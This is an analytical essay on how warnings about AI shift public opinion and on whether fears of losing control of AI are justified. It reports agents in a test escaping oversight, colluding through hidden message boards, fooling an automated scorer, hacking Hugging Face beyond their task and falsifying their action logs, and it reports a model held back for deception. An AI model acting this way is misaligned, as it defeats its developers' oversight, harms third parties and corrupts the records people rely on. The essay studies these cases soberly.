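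Reading a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers has little effect on support for developing it. In the experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some Americans read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it could end humanity. Fifty-nine per cent of the first group supported developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of the second and 58 per cent of people who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing film robots, which made no difference. This is modest evidence against the idea that film images frighten people, although most participants must have seen such robots many times before.

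Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave one group a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI and another group an article of similar length on its risks. Both covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how the two articles changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group:

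| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no reliable effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no reliable effect | +0.31 |

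(The identical figures in the second and third rows are how the researchers reported them, and may be a coincidence or a slip.)

The risks article moved opinion two to three times as far as the benefits article. It also slightly lowered people's confidence that science can solve problems. The risks article's larger effect fits Slovic's argument that bad news weighs more than good, but the two articles may have differed in how well they were written.

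The design probably exaggerates the effects. The researchers asked about jobs, health care, safety and education immediately after people had read an article on those subjects. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this removed impatient people only from the other two groups, which weakens the random assignment. The risks article also combined several arguments, including errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance, so nobody can tell which one had an effect, and none of them is quite the fear of losing control.

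Telling people that a danger is closer doesn't necessarily alarm them more. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a co-author told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. Even if people ignore AI because it seems far off, as campaigners often assume, a date in a text evidently doesn't make it feel near.

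### Human-like wording

Many critics of AI coverage object to phrases such as "the model thinks" because they worry that readers will think software has a mind, and so trust it or fear it too much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such wording affects opinion.

The researchers recruited 900 Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles, either about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and purchases. The researchers had edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain version. Where the human-like version states that nobody fully understands how models "think and make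 the decisions they do", the plain version refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after the reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good or bad for society.

Directly comparing the answers from before and after would be misleading, because the questions on control changed. The researchers first asked about fairly mild claims, such as that people may rely too much on AI, and later about more alarming ones, including that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement fell in every group, most likely because the later claims were harder to accept.

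The researchers dealt with this by using a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another:

effect of wording = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

Everyone answered the same questions, so the switch to harder ones should affect both groups equally and cancel out. For the articles on language models, the effect on agreement that humans might lose control was

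−0.29 − (−0.41) = +0.12

and for those on recommendation systems it was

−0.75 − (−0.69) = −0.06

The average of the two is +0.03 on a five-point scale, which is next to nothing.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't provide evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

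A factor of 1 favours neither possibility. The researchers treated a factor between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect, and above 10 as strong evidence. Values below ⅓ are evidence for no effect. The factor for loss of control was 0.14, so the results were about seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88 per cent (7.14 ÷ 8.14).

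For 12 of the 13 outcomes, there was at least moderate evidence that human-like wording had no effect. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect would be an eighth of the scale. Under that assumption, 17 of 26 results gave moderate evidence of no effect when the two technologies were analysed separately. When the researchers halved the expected size, only five did. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sizeable effect of wording, but it can't rule out a small one, which might still matter if millions of people read such phrases every day.

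The versions also differed only slightly in how human-like their language was. Participants who read the plain version had presumably been hearing for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", and the survey itself asked them about AI systems that may "act" in ways nobody understands. An hour without such words is unlikely to undo that. Editors may still have good reasons to avoid them, such as accuracy, but changing a few verbs probably won't calm their readers.

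### The group that read warnings

Hou and colleagues also tested whether one reading session could change people's minds. They gave 97 of the 815 participants excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

These people's average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence that their views on loss of control changed was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68.

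It would be strange if articles largely about dangerous, uncontrollable AI affected every opinion except the one about control. The likeliest explanation is again the change of questions. For this group, the researchers compared people only with their own earlier answers, so nothing cancelled out the switch to more alarming claims. Agreement fell by 0.14 among those who read the warnings, but by an average of 0.35 among those who read neutral articles about language models. Subtracting one from the other gives

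−0.14 − (−0.35) = +0.21

In this comparison, the warnings may have raised concern about losing control by about a fifth of a point. The researchers did not plan the comparison and the group was small, so this is only weak evidence. The effect on views of society is also larger when measured this way, because readers of the neutral articles about language models became slightly more positive. Relative to those readers, people who read the warnings moved by −0.53 rather than −0.40.

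The researchers also had all participants describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Those who had read the warnings described the chatbot in more human terms the second time. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, although the Bayes factor they give, 2.67, falls within the range they define as inconclusive. If the finding holds up, alarm about AI may lead people to talk about it as if it were human, rather than such talk leading to alarm.

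### Choosing the best and worst message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 short messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans looked at four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling.

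This method is called best-worst choice, or maximum difference scaling. People who rate messages one by one tend to give them all high marks, and people who have to rank 18 at once get tired. Choosing the best and worst of four is easier and forces a decision. Each person did it 15 times with random selections, and so saw each message about three times. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (number of "best" choices − number of "worst" choices) ÷ number of appearances

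In an invented example, a message appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or about 0.17. A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of the six topics. Messages about children were also the most consistent, scoring about equally well however they were phrased.

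Comparing messages with each other shows which ones people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Every group saw a message, so even the top-ranked theme may have persuaded nobody, and the lowest-ranked may have persuaded many people, though slightly less than the others did. Catastrophe ranked last, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did raise concern about it, so a message can rank last and still have an effect.

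Each theme's score was also based on only three messages, so one weak message could lower it considerably. The mental health theme scored much lower because of a message about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero. The ranking can't show whether three differently written messages about losing control would have done better or worse.

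Messages about jobs tested well, but they may not lead people to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer. They more often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The paper's four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise awareness of AI's risks. They want a public movement for stricter AI policy, and the paper recommends a strategy for building one, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction come last.

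### Whether 2026 changed the answer

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation drew senators into the debate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concluded that warnings of extinction would not build a movement, but by the autumn of 2026 one such warning had spread further than perhaps any other message about AI.

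This counts against the paper's stronger claim, that many people may be incapable of engaging with such warnings, but much less against its practical advice. Views and speeches do not amount to a movement, polls found little change in public concern, and AI still ranked well below the cost of living. The opposition that clearly grew during the year was to local data centres, the kind of concrete grievance the paper recommends building on.

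Focus groups from the same summer suggest how an incident can change the effect of a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in late July and mid-August, in which participants used a dial to register their reactions as they listened. The July script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the company heads with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants no longer dismissed the danger as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the break-in before.

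The August extinction warning cited a real break-in, which made it less abstract than the message that did badly in 2025. The August result therefore supports the advice to be concrete, but weakens the case for avoiding talk of catastrophe altogether. However, this was not a randomised experiment. Between the rounds, the researchers also dropped an argument that AI makes people stupid, added one that it is dehumanising, and admitted in the script that the subject sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Participants also began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in August, though the script's reference to science fiction probably prompted this.

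The obvious next step would be to test the 18 messages again and add one about Hugging Face. If existential risk still came last, the paper's conclusion would be much stronger.

### An evening at Harvard

The talk at Harvard in March 2026, where the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 per cent, gave people far more information than a headline does. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. A moderator then spent 35 minutes questioning him and putting counterarguments to him, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

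The change in the median, from 50 to 70 per cent, makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of the median answers, "40–60%" before the event and "60–80%" after it. A few people near the boundary between two ranges can shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

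Those who knew least moved most. Before the talk, people's estimates had not differed much by how familiar they were with the subject, so the event itself seems to have created the gap:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
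| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The opposite shift among experts amounts to only two people, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the experts found some of the moderator's objections stronger than the newcomers did, such as the suggestion that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. It is just as likely that people who already know the arguments seldom change their minds in an hour.

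The audience was self-selected, and the results exclude half of the roughly 180 people there. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and anyone who left unconvinced would be among them. Some who stayed may have felt that they were expected to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so an answer of 70 per cent is not a forecast that catastrophe will happen.

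### From changed opinions to action

These studies used different questions, so their effects are not directly comparable, but dividing each shift by the width of its scale gives a rough idea of their size:

| Study | What people read or heard | Shift after a warning | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, +0.28 | 7% |
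| Mock news articles | About 400 words | AI's effect on jobs, health and so on, −0.80 | 13% |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | AI's effect on society, −0.40 | 10% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | An hour of talk and discussion | Mean estimate of catastrophe, +6.4 points | 6% |

The shifts are all noticeable but modest, and none would turn a contented person into a frightened one. People who read eight pages did not change their views more than people who read a short article, so beyond a certain point a longer message may add little. Many in the Harvard audience were already alarmed, so their views had less room to shift.

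Nobody checked a month later whether these changes had lasted. They may have faded, but such changes could also grow stronger if news outlets keep repeating the same warning, as they did in September 2026.

The experiments also differed from ordinary reading. Researchers supplied the text, paid most participants to read or listen carefully, and in some cases tested whether they had understood. People reading on a phone skip most of what they see, know who wrote the rest and often find a rebuttal directly underneath. Only the Harvard participants heard an extended reply to the warning, and many newcomers among them still became more worried. But that reply came from a polite moderator, and the study did not test what happens when a president calls the risk a hoax.

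There is least evidence on whether messages lead people to act. In the experiment with mock articles, the warning lowered people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 points but raised the importance they gave to regulation by only 0.21. Perhaps most of them already wanted regulation, as polls suggest, and so their support could not rise much. Choosing a message that would make you write to your representative is also much easier than writing the letter. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that, in a climate experiment, emotional messages written as if by a person in the future stirred people's feelings but did not make them more likely to act on climate change.

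Support for rules on AI may not depend on fear of catastrophe. In the July focus groups, Engagious found that participants backed all six proposed measures, including an emergency off switch and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of voters in general, someone can campaign for an off switch without arguing about extinction.

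## How far the fear of losing control is justified

A voter can support an off switch for AI without deciding how likely it is that anyone will need one. Judging whether the fear is justified means looking at the argument that AI systems could escape control, the best objections to that argument, and what such systems have done so far. The old stories behind the fear and the motives of the companies that repeat it don't show whether it is justified.

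### The argument as a chain of claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability. He hoped this would make disagreement more productive, since a critic can say which claim is wrong.

Carlsmith starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans may therefore have a reason to gain money, access or influence and to hold on to them, even if nobody asked it to. He thinks this sets AI apart from earlier dangerous technologies, because a capable AI system with the wrong goal might resist people's efforts to fix the problem, whereas radioactive contamination is only hard to clean up.

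The claims cover the period up to 2070, and each estimate assumes that all the earlier claims are true:

| Claim | Estimate | Chance that this and all earlier claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
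| It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

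In one line, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith gave the third claim only 40 per cent because developers can train systems hard against any power-seeking they can see, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. But a system might behave well in tests in order to be released, or a company might release a doubtful system because it is profitable.

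On the fourth claim, he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such damage. He still thought the claim more likely than not, because less careful developers would press ahead and others would feel they had to follow.

Small disagreements about the claims add up. Someone who is ten percentage points more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first five gets

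0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

and someone who is ten points more optimistic gets

0.55 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 2%

When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He said that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. It's possible to get close to that figure without becoming more pessimistic about how AI systems will behave. A reader in late 2026 who regards the first two claims as practically settled would multiply only the last four:

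0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

### What multiplying can hide

Critics of this kind of calculation say that splitting an argument into many steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". It arises partly because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 80 per cent, the conclusion can't come out higher than 51 per cent with three steps, 26 per cent with six, or 7 per cent with twelve. The result depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the argument into, which has nothing to do with the danger.

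People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, then developers have failed badly and governments haven't stopped them, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also skip a step. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepted this last point and said his method gives a lower bound.

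As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three claims instead of six. Multiplied together, his estimates of 65, 35 and 20 per cent again gave about 5 per cent. He conceded that this was a weak check, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the six.

The objection doesn't show that the true risk is higher than 5 per cent, since some disasters do need many things to go wrong. Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect his figure was too high. He thought detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who worried about it. The 5 per cent is one informed person's judgement, and its main merit is that anyone can see how he reached it.

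### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI could transform the economy and society, but expect this to take decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference.

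They also deny that intelligence brings power by itself, and they consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent. They argue that humans owe their power to tools and that AI is one more tool. People can keep control of it by monitoring it, auditing it, building in automatic cut-offs and giving it no more access than a task needs. They expect this to make up a growing share of human work.

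One familiar worry is that a machine will take an order too literally and wreck the world in carrying it out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a new system would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it that much power, and that one without common sense would fail there. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. There have been no AI takeovers from which to estimate the chance of one, so nobody can be sure that it isn't zero.

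The two thought it strange that interest in their essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they ask how reliable people's evidence can have been if one product changed their view of where AI is heading. The same question applies to anyone who adopts the opposite view because of a single frightening incident.

In May 2026, they replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but not the one about safety. The essay recommends resilience, which means helping hospitals, power grids and other likely targets to withstand attacks, rather than restricting who can have advanced AI. It is mostly about misuse, and they admit that the slow spread of AI, though reassuring about jobs, is less so about attackers, who don't have to wait for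 organisations to adopt anything. This also matters for loss of control, because an AI agent acting against its developers' wishes wouldn't have to wait either.

Narayanan restated the position in his keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* on 9 July 2026. He called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why he wasn't worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The day before, on 8 July, OpenAI's agents had begun posting on a secret message board, which the public learned about in August.

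### Where the two sides part

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict limits hold back its progress, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

How fast AI spreads matters a great deal for jobs but less for loss of control, because a system can do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer adopts it. The dispute about superintelligence also matters less than one might expect. Someone who finds the term hopelessly vague can still accept Carlsmith's first claim, which requires only a system that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

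A more important disagreement is whether people can control AI systems that have the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that monitoring, limited access and similar measures can keep the danger low even if developers never learn to give systems exactly the goals they want. If they are right, Carlsmith's third claim could be true without much harm resulting. The AI Futures Project thinks these measures are not enough. A system more capable than the people guarding it might find a gap they have missed.

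The remaining dispute is about how to treat a danger that has no track record. The AI Futures Project objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that acting on such risks would permanently expand governments' power over what people may build and publish. More evidence would help but wouldn't end the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether it would be worse to neglect a real danger or to expand government power over one that proves unfounded.

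### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 bear most directly on the question of control. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The attack came from agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had not known that they were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

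OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. Many of these had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Over several days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining it anyway.

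Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. It was one under the European Union's wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. For several days they acted against their developers' wishes and nobody at OpenAI stopped them. The incident doesn't seem to meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people could still stop the agents and did regain control.

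The break-in supports Carlsmith's starting point. Nobody told the agents to gain access to another company's computers, yet they did so because it was useful for something else. Melanie Mitchell had objected that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources, but how people behave is now a less reassuring guide to how AI agents will behave.

The agents' behaviour gives little support to the idea that machines hate people or want to rule them. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put much more effort into fooling the automated scorer. They also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. The falsifications were minor, but developers rely on such records to learn what their systems have done.

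Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of rogue machines is a distraction. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She adds that the company benefits if people believe the models have intentions of their own.

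Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but even if the company is to blame for failing to contain the agents, their behaviour can still teach us something about them. The case is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. If Khlaaf is right, the kinds of safeguard they recommend might have worked, but were missing from a leading AI company's test of hacking ability, where one would expect to find them.

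The investigation also left a good deal uncertain. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the compromise of the company's own systems continued after the period under review.

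Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish as much detail as it did, so a less open company could have a similar record that outsiders never see.

Carlsmith expected failures like this to come before any catastrophe, and part of his hope was that people would respond to them. The break-in is therefore evidence that the danger is real, but it could also reduce the danger if companies act on it. It caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and it does not show that a system could keep power once people were determined to take it away.

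### The model that OpenAI held back

Two months after the break-in, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

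This is somewhat reassuring, because Carlsmith's third and fourth claims depend on companies releasing systems that look attractive but have dangerous tendencies. Here a company found such tendencies before release and gave up a launch because of them. This suggests that tests can catch some problems and that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure.

The decision does not show that anyone had lost control of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model can fail an alignment test by misleading a user about something trivial, and without the full results outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. The decision also doesn't show that testing catches everything, because a model that hid its faults well would have passed. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so the safeguard depends on the company remaining willing to disappoint its customers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz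 notes in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### What experts expect

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The two medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe with one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but even specialists' estimates evidently depend on the wording.

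The spread of answers is more informative than the median. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite the survey's finding that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent in their model of whether countries would agree to a pause, and call the figure evidence-based. The survey is compatible with 15 per cent, but also with 2 or 30 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer.

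The disagreement may arise partly because some experts are less familiar with ideas about AI risk. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that they fell into two camps, which saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Carlsmith's argument, which holds that power would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the argument convinces people who hear it, or because people who are already worried are more likely to look for it.

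The public rates the chance of extinction from AI higher than experts do. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, Americans' median estimate for this century was 15 per cent, three times the usual median among researchers, although the questions were not identical.

The German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2026, allows a closer comparison. The answers to related statements help to explain why the public, unlike the academic experts, leaned towards expecting people to lose control of AI within ten years. On the study's scale from −100 to +100, the average likelihood scores were:

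| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | +58 | +45 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |
| acts according to moral concepts | +11 | −32 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |

The experts thought it less likely than the public did that AI would be more intelligent than humans (−6 against +18), but more likely that it would optimise itself and make independent decisions that affect people's lives. They also expected it to behave better than the public did. They were much more doubtful that AI would be conscious or see humans as a threat, which is how films usually explain a revolt. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on either of these. It mainly requires a capable system with the wrong goal, and the experts' answer about moral concepts suggests they are only mildly confident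 that developers will avoid building one.

Across all 71 statements, the experts saw less risk than the public (an average of +19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5). The researchers caution that people gave quick reactions to short statements, and that most differences between the groups were small. The study first appeared as a preprint in December 2024, so the answers were already old when the journal published them, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

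Experts on how AI works aren't necessarily experts on how companies and governments will handle it, and Carlsmith's chain of premises depends on both. Experts' disagreement is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of either catastrophe or safety. When so many researchers put the chance of a permanent disaster at 10 per cent or more, it is reasonable for a layperson to be concerned about it, but not to expect it.

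### Four tests for a claim about AI

A reader without technical training can still ask some useful questions about a claim, whether it is frightening or comforting.

Two questions help to judge whether a fear of losing control of AI is justified. The first is whether the fear names a mechanism. "An agent with access to a company's records may delete them to finish its task" names one, but "AI will turn on us" does not. The second is what evidence would count against the fear. If someone says that a badly behaved model proves the danger and that a well-behaved one is only pretending, no result could change that person's mind.

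It also matters whether the claim rests on something a system has actually done, and under what conditions. The story of GPT-4 and the hired worker sounds different once readers know how much the researchers helped the model.

Finally, a reader can ask whether anyone independent has confirmed the claim. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so nobody outside the company could check. The announcement may still have been accurate, but readers have less reason to rely on a claim that fails one of these tests.

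One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The first part of this claim is well supported, because it rests on documented behaviour and the writer had seen the evidence on behalf of organisations independent of OpenAI.

The second part is a prediction, which the writer presents as a personal view. One possible mechanism is Carlsmith's suggestion that a capable system might behave well until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught. But the July agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so little documented behaviour supports this yet. More failures that people notice in time would count against the prediction, although the word "might" means that nothing could quite refute it. The possibility is worth preparing for, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

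One reassuring claim is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system without common sense would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The argument includes a mechanism, and a system that passed its early tests and then did serious harm would count against it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a documented case of tests stopping a model, though outsiders haven't confirmed the details.

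The July break-in, which outsiders did examine, is harder to reconcile with this argument. The trouble began during a test, and the agents spent much of their effort on fooling the scorer. Some of them noted that the attack was outside their task before they joined it, so they had not misunderstood their instructions. The argument works well against the over-literal machine of the old stories, but less well against a system that understands what people want and does something else.
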